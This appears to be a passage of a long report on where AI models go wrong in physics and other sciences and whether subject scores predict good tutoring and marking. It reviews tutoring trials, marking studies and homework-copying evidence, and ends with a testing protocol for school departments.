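Suppose a model remembers that mechanical energy stays constant, and sets the bullet's kinetic energy equal to the energy needed to lift the block:

½ × 0.010 × 300² = 2.00 × 9.80 × h, so h ≈ 23 m

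The arithmetic is correct and the law is real, but it doesn't apply to the collision. As the bullet burrows into the block, most of its kinetic energy turns into heat. Momentum does stay constant, so the speed V just after the impact follows from

0.010 × 300 = 2.00 × V, so V = 1.5 m/s

From then on mechanical energy is constant, and the block rises

h = V²/2g = 1.5²/(2 × 9.80) ≈ 0.11 m

The wrong answer is 200 times too large, because the collision left only 2.25 J of the original 450 J as kinetic energy.

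This could be a failure of knowledge, because someone who fully understands the law also knows when it applies. It could equally be a failure of reasoning, because the model may know the condition and not have checked it. A few follow-up questions would help to decide:

| What the model does | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Says, when asked directly, that mechanical energy stays constant in such a collision | It lacks the condition |
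| Answers that question correctly, but solves the problem only after a reminder | It has the condition but didn't recall it when needed |
| Still fails with the condition and the momentum law in the prompt | It reasons badly from what it has |

In the middle case, whether the failure is labelled as missing knowledge or faulty reasoning depends on how the model is tested. KRUX would supply the condition and count the failure as missing knowledge when the answer improved. The method behind SciReas-Pro would give the model more time and count the same failure as faulty reasoning when the model recalled the condition. Checking each step against a textbook might find no fault, since "energy is conserved" is a true statement. In Yang and colleagues' training, the set-up reward could penalise the false assumption and the solving reward could penalise the violation of momentum conservation.

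A wrong answer can be attributed to missing knowledge when the model lacks a necessary fact altogether, and to faulty reasoning when the prompt contains everything the model needs. Failures to use a fact the model has don't fit cleanly into either category, and they seem to be common. Calderon and colleagues found many facts that models had stored but couldn't recall, and olympiad medallists found that GPT-5 sometimes wrote consistent equations for the wrong physical situation.

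### Results that would favour each view

If the step-based view is right, giving a model every fact and law it needs should raise biology scores close to 100%, while physics and mathematics scores should stay lower, especially on problems with long solutions. KRUX comes closest to this experiment, but Li and colleagues didn't report how much the facts helped in each subject or at each solution length.

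If the training view is right, the cause of a model's errors should depend on what it was trained on. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this on SciReas-Pro. Training on mathematics raised Qwen's score on questions with numbers from 14.3% to 17.6%, but hardly raised its score on the rest. Training on science raised its score on questions without numbers from 12.5% to 23.9%, though there were only 88 of these. Stronger evidence would be two differently trained versions of one model that failed the same physics questions, one because it lacked the laws and the other because it misapplied them.

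If the tests are at fault, neither more facts nor better reasoning should help much, because many of the answers marked wrong were right. In physics, Ansari and colleagues blamed most of GPT-5.6-Sol's lost marks on the questions or the marking. Researchers would have to correct the questions and the marking before they could learn anything from the errors of a model that strong.

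## Whether a subject score predicts good tutoring and marking

In all the tests so far, the model answers the questions itself. A school that buys an AI tutor, or a university that tries automatic marking, needs a model that can respond to a learner's answers. A model that answers physics questions well may also be good at this, or it may teach badly.

### Solving, explaining, diagnosing and marking

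Teaching involves at least four tasks. In the skier problem, *solving* means working out that the skier's acceleration is 0.74 m/s². *Explaining* means helping a pupil understand why the normal force is mg cos θ and not mg. *Diagnosing* means using a pupil's answer to work out what they misunderstood. *Marking* means giving that answer the same mark a good examiner would.

To diagnose a mistake, a tutor needs to know more than the correct solution. A pupil who answers 0.72 m/s² has probably assumed that the normal force equals the skier's full weight. A pupil who answers 0.71 may understand the physics but have rounded the sine to 0.17 and the cosine to 0.98 too early. The first pupil needs help with the forces and the second only needs to keep more decimal places, but a tutor who sees just the two numbers could easily give both the same advice.

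Marking depends on the scheme as well as the physics. Suppose a scheme gives one mark each for the component of gravity along the slope, the normal force, the friction law and the final acceleration. The pupil who got 0.72 earns the marks for gravity and friction but loses the one for the normal force. They get the last mark only if the scheme rewards correct working after an earlier mistake, so their total is either 2 or 3 out of 4.

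If the training view is right, models should improve faster at solving problems than at the other three tasks, because a program can't easily check whether an explanation cleared up a pupil's confusion.

### The case for using subject scores as a first filter

A model that can't solve a problem is unlikely to explain it well, and learners often don't notice when it is wrong. Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation* describes a study in which AI feedback on physics was wrong in about one case in five. The students who tested it, all Physics Olympiad participants, caught the error in only 2 of 38 cases, and most pupils would probably catch fewer.

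A teacher can also get a subject score in an afternoon by trying a model on a few past papers, while a trial with students takes months.

Results from undergraduate physics show how useful this check once was. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 30 problems, ten each in classical mechanics, quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. Each model solved every problem three times. People marked the solutions and gave no marks if a model forced the right number out of faulty steps. The researchers grouped the models into three generations by release date, and the table shows the average scores in percent.

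| Generation | Model | Mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 85.2 | 85.1 | 55.7 |
| 1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.2 | 87.5 | 74.6 |
| 2 | o1 | 90.4 | 95.2 | 77.7 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.9 | 98.2 | 75.8 |
| 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 89.0 |
| 3 | o3-mini | 99.0 | 98.8 | 90.5 |

A lecturer who chose GPT-4o as an electromagnetism tutor in late 2024 would have been using a model that lost almost half the marks on the course it was tutoring. By early 2025, o3-mini lost less than a tenth of the marks.

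The same check now excludes few leading models. In late 2025, Donaldson and colleagues gave newer models 18 of the same problems. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 96% and 100% in each of the three fields. These differences are too small for a lecturer to decide which model would teach the course best.

### What a good physics score can hide

Even within physics, one average can hide very different abilities. Some of the low scores in electromagnetism came from a single problem that required reading a circuit diagram. Models from the first two generations earned only 12–15% of the marks on this problem, and it accounted for nearly half of the marks that o1 lost in electromagnetism. The models often put resistors on the wrong branches, then correctly applied the laws for currents and voltages to the wrong circuit.

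In another problem, almost every model in the first three generations earned 10 of the 11 marks. These models calculated the magnetic flux correctly but got the direction of the induced current wrong. A student who asked one of them only which way the current flows would probably have got the wrong answer, despite the model's score of 91%.

Quantum mechanics was worth the most marks, and four of the six models did best in it. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that its formal algebra suits language models. This fits poorly with the view that physics is hard for models mainly because of its long derivations.

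Newer models read diagrams much better. On 15 new problems that all required a diagram, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% in mechanics and electromagnetism and 96% in quantum mechanics. The older GPT-4o and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes treated a horizontal force on a block as parallel to the slope, as it is in most textbook problems. A tutor that makes this mistake could tell a pupil who had read the diagram correctly that they were wrong.

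School-level physics shows similar weaknesses. In *How Well Do AI Systems Solve AP Physics?*, Paul, Kaur and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots the written questions from ten years of two AP exams. They used free or standard versions, as most pupils would. Three physicists scored the answers with the official guidelines, and the average scores ranged from 82% to 92%.

Claude Sonnet 4 came first in Physics 1, with 91.7%, but third in Physics 2, with 84.1%. Its Physics 1 scores ranged from 72% on the 2017 exam to 100% on the 2021 exam. A teacher who tries a model on only one past exam could therefore badly misjudge it.

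The kinds of mistake a model makes matter more to a teacher than its average score. All four models misread diagrams and graphs, gave wrong directions for vectors, confused the layout of circuits and wrote incomplete or misleading explanations. They were much better at routine algebra. Pupils also find diagrams and directions difficult, so these models may have been least reliable where pupils needed the most help.

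### Feedback on learners' work

A model can give good feedback without solving the whole problem by itself. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) describes a system on Imperial College London's homework platform, Lambda Feedback. On early undergraduate homework, the system's feedback was about as good as human experts' on the measures used. On a small set of more advanced and unusual questions, it had some successes but significant gaps.

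These results partly support the use of subject scores, since feedback got worse on harder mathematics. But the system lets an instructor prepare some intermediate steps in advance, and the quality of the feedback then depends on that preparation as well as on the model.

Good explanations may also matter less than they seem to. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* argues that people learn more from a well-designed set of questions than from explanations, which are language models' main strength. Good questions have to be precise and accurate, and models still make things up. The article also argues that an AI tutor needs to do better than textbooks and older tutoring software, which contain almost no errors.

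*What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026) cites reviews in which intelligent tutoring systems, the computer tutors that preceded language models, could match human tutors. These systems typically work with problems and solutions that people have prepared, so they couldn't attempt an unfamiliar physics exam. Good tutoring therefore doesn't require a broad ability to solve problems if someone else has supplied the problems and answers. A chatbot that has to answer any question a pupil asks needs that ability much more.

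### Trials of AI tutors

The best way to find out whether a tutor works is to assign learners to it at random and measure what they learn, but few such trials exist. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers on AI in schools, collected by October 2025, and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 measured effects on pupils in American schools. Tools designed for teaching, which guide pupils through the steps, looked more promising than general chatbots.

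Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 2026) reports that teaching mathematics with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), which covers the same study, adds that one AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback. A subject score would have measured the tools' accuracy but not this weakness. The researchers also call the evidence for AI tutors "lacking", although the British government plans to offer them to disadvantaged students.

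A separate trial at one English sixth-form college suggests that human tutors may do some things better than AI tutors. The University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025) describes how 150 students each worked on eight difficult mathematics questions. One group used an AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy, another had one-to-one help from a teacher, and a third used a search engine with its AI features switched off. Both the AI tutor and the teachers gave hints but not answers.

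Students with a teacher solved more problems than those with an AI tutor or search, according to Eastmoney's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The AI group reported more effort than the teacher group. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the search group. Only 154 questionnaires were usable, so the difference in stress between the AI and teacher groups is about seven students.

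Megan Ennion, who led the trial, suggests that the AI helped students keep going, while teachers were better at noticing confusion and frustration and changing their approach. A model could answer every question on a mathematics exam correctly and still be bad at these parts of teaching.

Another British trial, described in Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, had the opposite result. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. In each tutoring session, pupils randomly received a human tutor, prewritten hints or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. LearnLM was as good as the human tutors at helping pupils correct their mistakes. On later, harder topics, pupils succeeded 66% of the time after LearnLM, 61% after a human tutor and 56% after prewritten hints.

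Eedi has a possible explanation. The developers had told LearnLM to ask pupils about their thinking and let them find their own mistakes, while the human tutors tended to identify the misconception and fix it as fast as they could. One tutor said afterwards that the AI gave the kind of feedback they would give if they had more time.

These tutors were experienced mathematics teachers, who could presumably solve almost any problem set for 13-year-olds. If their pupils really did learn less, the cause was probably how they taught, not their mathematical ability. But the trial was exploratory and the difference was only 5 percentage points. Human tutors also supervised LearnLM and approved 76.4% of its messages with little or no editing, so the result doesn't show how well LearnLM would teach unsupervised.

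AI can also help human tutors instead of replacing them. In a second trial, described by Stanford SCALE, a system called Tutor CoPilot gave tutors suggestions during their sessions, and the share of students who mastered a topic rose by 4 percentage points. Fesler and colleagues report that this kind of support can be especially useful to less experienced tutors. The benefit therefore depends on what the tutor can already do, as well as on how good the model is.

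### Whether learners use the tutor

An AI tutor's knowledge makes no difference if pupils don't ask it anything. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly assigned pupils used Khan Academy's exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The developers had set up Khanmigo to coach pupils without giving them answers.

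Over a school year, pupils in the Khanmigo group gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more in mathematics than the others. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The estimated gain from a full year of active use was 0.14 standard deviations, which would move the same pupil to about the 56th.

The median pupil messaged Khanmigo on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A more accurate model could have helped only in the sessions where pupils used it.

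The gain may have come entirely from Khan Academy's exercises, which pupils did as well as using the AI tutor. Khan Academy, which has an interest in the result, notes that ordinary mathematics practice software usually produces gains of 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations. It adds that the comparison group used other educational software, which could have reduced the measured benefit.

University trials have had even more varied results. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), students on a Harvard physics course learned more with a specially designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of only listening. This shows that an AI tutor can work well in physics, where earlier models scored badly.

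But in a larger trial at an American public university, access to an AI tutor lowered students' final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) quotes the results for 2,379 undergraduates in several disciplines. A drop of this size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Participation on the course website also fell, by 0.90 standard deviations, and the trial's researchers suggest that the tutor may have displaced existing learning activities. If so, even a tutor that never made a mistake could have lowered grades.

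Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a similar contrast between AI mathematics practice that may help struggling middle schoolers and an AI assistant that harmed college students' grades. The results of these trials don't follow the order of subject scores. AI tutors did worse than human tutors in some mathematics trials and slightly better in another. The trials differ in their models, learners and measures, so they can't show that subject scores are irrelevant. But how pupils used a tutor and how it responded seem to have mattered more than a few points of accuracy.

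A larger British trial may show how much an AI tutor improves when it has information about its pupils. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026) describes four groups, two of which will have AI tutors with different information. One of these tutors will receive each pupil's past results, earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum. If both tutors use the same model, its subject score can't explain a difference in what their pupils learn.

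### Marking physics solutions

Donaldson and colleagues also tested their first six models as markers. Each model used an official mark scheme to mark three GPT-4o solutions to each of 18 problems. The researchers compared the models' marks with human markers' marks by fitting a straight line. A perfect marker's line would start at 0% and rise one point for every point the human gave.

The line for o1 started at 88.3% and rose by only 0.11 points for each human point. The line for o3-mini, the best marker, started at 31.4% and rose by 0.69. The table shows what these lines predict:

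| Human mark | Predicted mark from o1 | Predicted mark from o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 31% |
| 50% | 94% | 66% |
| 100% | 99% | 100% |

o1 had earned 90% in mechanics and 95% in quantum mechanics, but its marks barely distinguished a worthless solution from a perfect one. DeepSeek-V3 solved the problems almost as well as o3-mini. Yet o3-mini was the only one of the six whose marks rose at all in proportion to the human marks. The lines for the other five rose by between about 0.10 and 0.31.

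The set-up may explain some of this. The models marked all three solutions to a problem at once, so a good first solution may have raised the marks for the other two. In later tests, the researchers had models mark one solution at a time. GPT-4o wrote all the solutions, and its mistakes may differ from those of students.

The best solver was also the best marker, which gives some support for using subject scores as a filter. The late-2025 models were also better at both tasks, and gave fewer undeserved marks. They reliably recognised fully correct handwritten work, but still had trouble giving partial credit for flawed or incomplete reasoning, which is the kind of work that most of a marker's difficult decisions are about.

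Marking became much less reliable when the researchers gave the models only the total number of marks for each question, without a mark scheme. A model with a scheme can compare a student's work with a correct solution it has been given, so its own ability to solve the problem may matter less.

### Marking school exams

Results from marking GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at about 16, are much more encouraging. Researchers collected 32,534 pupils' answers, some handwritten, to 328 mock exam questions in five subjects. Two examiners had marked each answer. The leading models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other.

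In all the subjects, including on English essays and untidy handwritten mathematics, the models agreed with examiners about as closely as examiners agreed with each other. Model size made little difference. If marking depended heavily on being able to solve the questions, larger models should have marked clearly better, and agreement should have varied more between subjects. But GCSE questions are easy enough that even a small model may be able to answer most of them.

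A model can agree with a consensus mark, such as the average of two examiners' marks, more closely than the examiners agree with each other, even if its own marks are more erratic than theirs. This is possible because averaging cancels some of the examiners' errors. If all the markers make independent errors, and each examiner's errors have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two examiners' marks has a variance of 2σ². If the model's errors have a standard deviation of *m*, the difference between its marks and the examiners' average has a variance of m² + σ²/2. This is the smaller variance whenever *m* is less than about 1.22σ, so the model can appear to agree better even when the standard deviation of its errors is up to about 22% larger than an examiner's.

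GCSE marking also differs from marking undergraduate physics. School exam schemes usually divide an answer into small points, so a marker rarely has to follow a page of algebra after an early mistake. The GCSE results are good evidence of how well the models mark school exams like these, but they can't show that the same models would mark a long derivation well.

### Marking essays and biology

Biology questions may be easy for a model to answer but hard for it to mark. Suppose an exam includes the question "Why do muscles produce lactic acid during a sprint?" A model can easily recall that the muscles don't get enough oxygen, so they also respire without it, which produces lactic acid. But if a pupil writes that the muscles "run out of air and make energy another way", the model has to decide whether "air" is close enough to "oxygen" and whether the pupil needs to name the process, and knowing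 the correct answer isn't enough to settle either.

Essays leave even more to the marker's judgement. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than people and were not a reliable guide to students' performance. A university could correct for a constant excess by subtracting the same amount from every mark, but that wouldn't help if a model overrates weak essays and underrates strong ones.

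The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test of three leading systems on more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities. The systems' marks fell in the same degree class as the human marks only about half the time, and the systems often misjudged the best and worst essays. The researchers warn that such marking would make grades more alike and underestimate brilliant work.

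Matching half the grades may not take much skill. If half the essays in a course had earned an upper second, the second-highest British degree class, a program that gave every essay an upper second would also match half the grades. A university therefore needs to know how well a marker grades the best and worst essays, as well as how often its grades match overall.

The same systems were better at writing feedback. The University of Cambridge reports that their comments were three to eight times as long as those of the original markers. When the researchers limited the AI comments to a similar length, staff and students found it difficult to tell them from human ones. A reader could therefore easily trust a wrong mark because the feedback beside it looks like an experienced marker's. This resemblance doesn't show that the comments were correct or useful.

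## How schools and universities can use subject profiles

A school that knows a model's subject profile still has to decide what pupils and staff may use the model for. It could allow AI in some subjects and restrict it in others, set rules by task instead of by subject, or allow AI widely and rely on general safeguards such as calculators and checks by teachers.

### Rules by subject

Rules by subject are simple because pupils know which lesson they are in, each department can set its own rule, and teachers can enforce it without examining what a pupil typed. When a model's scores differ greatly between subjects, such rules also prevent many wrong answers. For example, it would have made sense to keep GPT-4o out of electromagnetism courses in 2024.

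Official guidance in England gives schools some of the information they need for such rules. In *Generative AI*, its product safety standards updated in January 2026, the Department for Education expects suppliers to state the age group and subject a product is for, and to back their claims with evidence. But the standards are the same for every subject.

The main problem is that a subject is too broad for a single rule. Models do far worse in stereochemistry than in physical chemistry, so one rule for all of chemistry would be wrong for one of them. The ranking of subjects also depends on the test, so a school that has seen results from only one test could easily restrict the wrong subject.

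A ban in every subject would avoid this problem. Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reports that the British minister Paul Waugh took this position in November. The Department for Education's standards cover personal tutors and chatbots made for schools, so Waugh may have meant only general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Rules by task

A rule based on the task might let pupils ask AI to explain why the normal force on a slope is mg cos θ, or why muscles produce lactic acid, but not to do their physics or biology homework. The best argument for such a rule is that, in every subject, what pupils learn depends on whether they do the thinking themselves.

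The Department for Education's standards come closest to this policy. Suppliers choose from a list of uses, such as marking, tutoring or help with writing, and some standards apply only to certain uses. A tutoring product should begin with hints or partial steps, ask the learner to try, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. If it also has a mode that gives full solutions more readily, pupils should need a teacher's approval, or at least face some obstacle, before switching to it.

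An experiment by Reyes, of Middlebury College, supports the distinction between using AI to explain concepts and using it to generate text. Reyes randomly assigned 211 undergraduates to write essays with or without AI. A week later, all the students wrote without it, and those who had previously been given AI wrote better essays in style and relevance. The gains were larger among students who had used AI to explain concepts. Students who had used it to generate text lost their early improvement once they no longer had access. However, students who ask for explanations may differ from the others in motivation, so the type of use may not fully explain these results.

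The type of task can matter within one subject too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics course. Study time on word problems, which AI answers easily, fell relative to time on problems that use graphs. A rule for mathematics as a whole would not account for this difference.

Rules based on the task are harder to enforce. A teacher can't see what a pupil asks at home, and a model asked to explain a problem may give the complete solution. Tasks also differ between courses. A rule that simply allows AI marking would cover both undergraduate physics and GCSEs, although models have marked GCSE answers much more reliably.

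### General safeguards

General safeguards don't depend on knowing a model's weaknesses in advance, so a school can keep them when the model changes. A calculator or short program removes arithmetic errors, looking up a source catches factual errors, and a teacher can catch either kind.

The Department for Education's policy paper *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* recommends that people use professional judgement to check anything AI produces. The department also trains staff to do this, and one module, *Interacting with generative AI in education*, covers how to use the tools and why their output needs checking.

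But each safeguard catches only some errors. In the problem of the bullet and the hanging block, neither a calculator nor a textbook would expose the wrong answer of 23 metres, because the arithmetic is right and the law is a real one. Readers would have to know that the law doesn't apply to the collision. The Department for Education says more generally that people can sense-check a result only if they already know enough to compare it with something. Learners usually know the least, so they are the worst placed to check.

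Teachers know more than their pupils but have little time to check answers. A teacher can check a 20-question worksheet in a few minutes before a lesson. If 30 pupils each put the same questions to a chatbot, it produces 600 responses, which would take a teacher five hours to read at half a minute each. Teacher checks are therefore a good safeguard for material that staff prepare in advance, but a weak one for pupils' conversations with a chatbot.

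### How many errors reach the learner

Whichever policy a school chooses, it needs to know how often pupils will meet a wrong answer. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in *n* questions is 1 − aⁿ. For a set of 20 questions, this gives:

| Accuracy | Average number of wrong answers | Chance of at least one wrong answer |
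|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 88% |
| 97% | 0.6 | 46% |
| 99.5% | 0.1 | 10% |

A rise of 2.5 percentage points in a subject profile, from 97% to 99.5%, cuts the number of 20-question problem sets that contain an error by almost four-fifths. At 99.5%, a class of 30 pupils who each ask the model all 20 questions will still receive about three wrong answers in total.

These figures also apply only if every question is equally hard for the model. Suppose a fifth of a physics course's questions include a diagram, and a model gets 99% of the written questions right but only 54% of those with diagrams. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so if all the questions were equally hard, a set of 20 would have an 88% chance of containing an error. The actual chance is 18% for a set of 20 written questions and almost 100% for a set of 20 diagram questions.

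An error does less harm if someone notices it. The Physics Olympiad participants who tested AI feedback caught only about one error in twenty. If pupils noticed errors at that rate, a model with 97% accuracy would leave at least one unnoticed error in 44% of 20-question sets, only slightly fewer than the 46% that contain any error. If pupils noticed 80% of errors, the figure would fall to 11%, the same as if they checked nothing and the model's accuracy rose to 99.4%.

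That test covered only physics, so it can't show whether learners miss more errors in a fluent explanation than in a calculation. They probably do, because a calculation is easier to check. A pupil who gets 2.7 m/s² for the skier's acceleration can compare it with the acceleration on a slope with no friction, which is 1.7 m/s². Friction can't increase the acceleration, so there must be a mistake. But a pupil who reads that glycolysis takes place in the mitochondria has to know the answer or look it up to find the error.

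But being able to check a calculation helps only if pupils do it, and many errors pass a quick check. An answer of 0.72 m/s² for the skier looks as reasonable as the correct 0.74. Pupils may also stop checking as models improve. A 90% accurate model makes about two errors in every problem set, which gives pupils a reason to be careful, but they may work through ten sets with a 99.5% accurate model before they meet an error.

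Students can misjudge their own progress as well as the model's answers. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes a study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. Even high achievers made this mistake, so a school can't rely on its best students to notice when AI isn't helping them learn.

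### Why average accuracy is not reliability

Two models with the same average score can be very different to use. In this invented example, model A has a 90% chance of getting any question right on each attempt. Model B always gets the same 90% of the questions right and the other 10% wrong. The last column shows the share of questions that a model gets right in all *k* attempts, usually written pass^k.

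| Model | mean@4 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | almost 100% | 66% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Pupils can check model A by asking the same question twice, because a wrong answer will usually be followed by a right one and they will see that the two disagree. Asking model B twice makes things worse, because it repeats its mistake and pupils take this as confirmation. But a teacher can find the questions model B gets wrong in advance and warn pupils about them, which is impossible with model A because it can fail on any question.

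Google DeepMind built a test to measure this kind of consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts that most people would find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers gave the prompts to 18 models several times.

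The top five models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all five scored 100% when one success in repeated attempts was enough. But when a model had to be right on every attempt and every version of a prompt, they averaged 85.8%. The best score was 92.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Rojas, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, 2026). Across all 18 models, the gap between the one-success score and the consistency score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A school needs results for the exact model it uses, because another model from the same company may be much less consistent.

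These scores exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it in at least one of four attempts, and they chose tasks on which a failure would look absurd. The prompts aren't school science questions, so the results give no error rate for biology or physics.

Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Models have also misread circuit diagrams and graphs in physics exams. For schools, switching on a longer thinking mode may therefore be a reasonable safeguard for written calculations but a poor one for questions with diagrams.

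### Homework that AI does well

Even a model that never made a mistake could harm learning, because pupils could hand in its answers as their own. The largest study of this, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in one county in China, with up to 30 months of records for each. The pupils reported when they had first used AI, and the local education authority supplied their homework scores, homework times and monthly exam results.

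The researchers tracked how pupils' results changed after they started using AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among pupils who never used it. The two groups had almost identical results before the AI users started. From six months after starting, the AI users scored 18% higher on homework and spent about 45 minutes on each assignment instead of 64, but they scored 20% lower on closed-book monthly exams.

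Scores on the high-stakes entrance exams fell more slowly, probably because those exams cover several years of work. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 24% lower on the senior high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the university entrance exam.

Monthly exam scores fell in every subject, by an average of 27% in the social sciences, 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. This order doesn't match how many pupils used AI in each subject. About 66% used it for mathematics, 55% for English and 30–40% for each of the others, but scores fell most in politics and geography.

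The losses were concentrated among pupils who seemed to be letting AI do their homework. After more than five months, 81% of the AI users were finishing assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than the quickest pupils without AI. These pupils scored high on homework and very low on exams. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored about the same as them on exams and higher on homework.

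If a school allows AI only in the subjects where its answers are most accurate, it allows AI where copying earns the highest marks. This is a serious objection to setting AI rules by subject. A rule based on the task can forbid copying in every subject, but teachers can't tell from homework scores whether pupils follow it. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with higher homework scores did worse in exams.

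The fall in monthly exam scores is large enough to call for some caution. It equals 1.4 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 8th. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* compares this with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria. The figure is so large partly because averaging across subjects shrinks the normal spread of scores. In mathematics alone, the fall was 0.84 standard deviations, which is still very large.

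Nobody assigned pupils to use AI at random, so something else could have caused both the AI use and the fall. The World Bank gives the example of a pupil whose parents leave to find work elsewhere. Strömberg and colleagues reply that a fall of 20% within six months is extremely rare among pupils who don't use AI, and happened to only five of them. Such events are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, which did assign AI at random to about 1,000 Turkish high school students, those with a tool that gave direct answers also scored lower, by 17%, on a closed-book mathematics exam.

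*Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* (Henkel, 2026) lists other weaknesses. Pupils reported their own AI use, the researchers knew only when each pupil opened and submitted an assignment, and the study gives little information about the quality of the exams. The last point matters less than it seems, because the result was similar on county-wide exams, which were the same for pupils at different schools.

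Two of the study's results are harder to explain. The time saved on homework was only 5–6% of weekly study time, which seems too little to lower exam scores by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that practice is an unusually effective way to learn, and that the same pupils probably let AI do other schoolwork too. The effect also shrank as models improved, from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. If more accurate answers did more harm, the effect should have grown, unless pupils and teachers were also adapting. The study is good evidence that copying answers harms learning, but it doesn't show that a more accurate model makes the harm worse.

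### A test a department could run

Published scores can't show how well a product will work on a particular course. National trials will help only partly. Parallel Parliament's *Education* quotes the British government on its own benchmarking, its trials of AI tutoring and its "testbeds" for educational technology, which are meant to help schools make informed choices. These may show which tools help pupils on average, but a physics department also needs to know whether its chosen product can read the circuit diagrams on its own worksheets. It could find out in five steps:

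1. Teachers collect questions from their own course, choosing ones that aren't online or changing the numbers and wording. Two of them agree on each answer before anyone sees the product's response, since many published tests contain wrong answers.
2. They use the exact product that pupils will use, with the same type of account and settings. If pupils will photograph a worksheet, the teachers do so too.
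3. They divide the questions by task. To test marking, they need real answers of every standard that two people have already marked, including very weak ones.
4. They try every question four times, in a new conversation each time, and record how many responses were right.
5. They keep the questions private and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

Before uploading pupils' work, the department should check what the supplier does with it. The Department for Education expects products not to use this work for training without permission from the copyright owner, who is normally the pupil, or from a parent if the pupil is a minor.

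Here is an invented set of results from a physics department that tested 20 questions for each of four tasks:

| Task | Right in all four attempts | Right in some attempts | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written calculations | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit diagrams | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Diagnosing a pupil's mistake | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Marking with a scheme | 11 | 6 | 3 |

This department could let pupils check written calculations with the product, but tell them not to rely on it for circuits. Teachers could use its diagnoses as suggestions, but should keep marking the work themselves.

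The test involves 320 responses, or more than five hours' work at a minute each, and is still too small to prove that a product is reliable. A model that gets 5% of questions wrong has about a 5% chance of getting 60 different questions right in a row. Teachers would need about 600 different questions answered without a mistake to rule out an error rate of 0.5% with the same confidence. The test is much better at finding serious weaknesses. If a product fails half the circuit questions, 20 of them are enough to reveal the problem.

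A new model can fix old weaknesses and introduce new ones, sometimes without any change to the product's name. The Department for Education expects suppliers to test new versions before release, but mainly to check that they meet its safety standards. A supplier could do that properly and still not notice that the new version is worse at marking physics, so the school department should ask to be told about every change of model and rerun its own questions before pupils use the new one.
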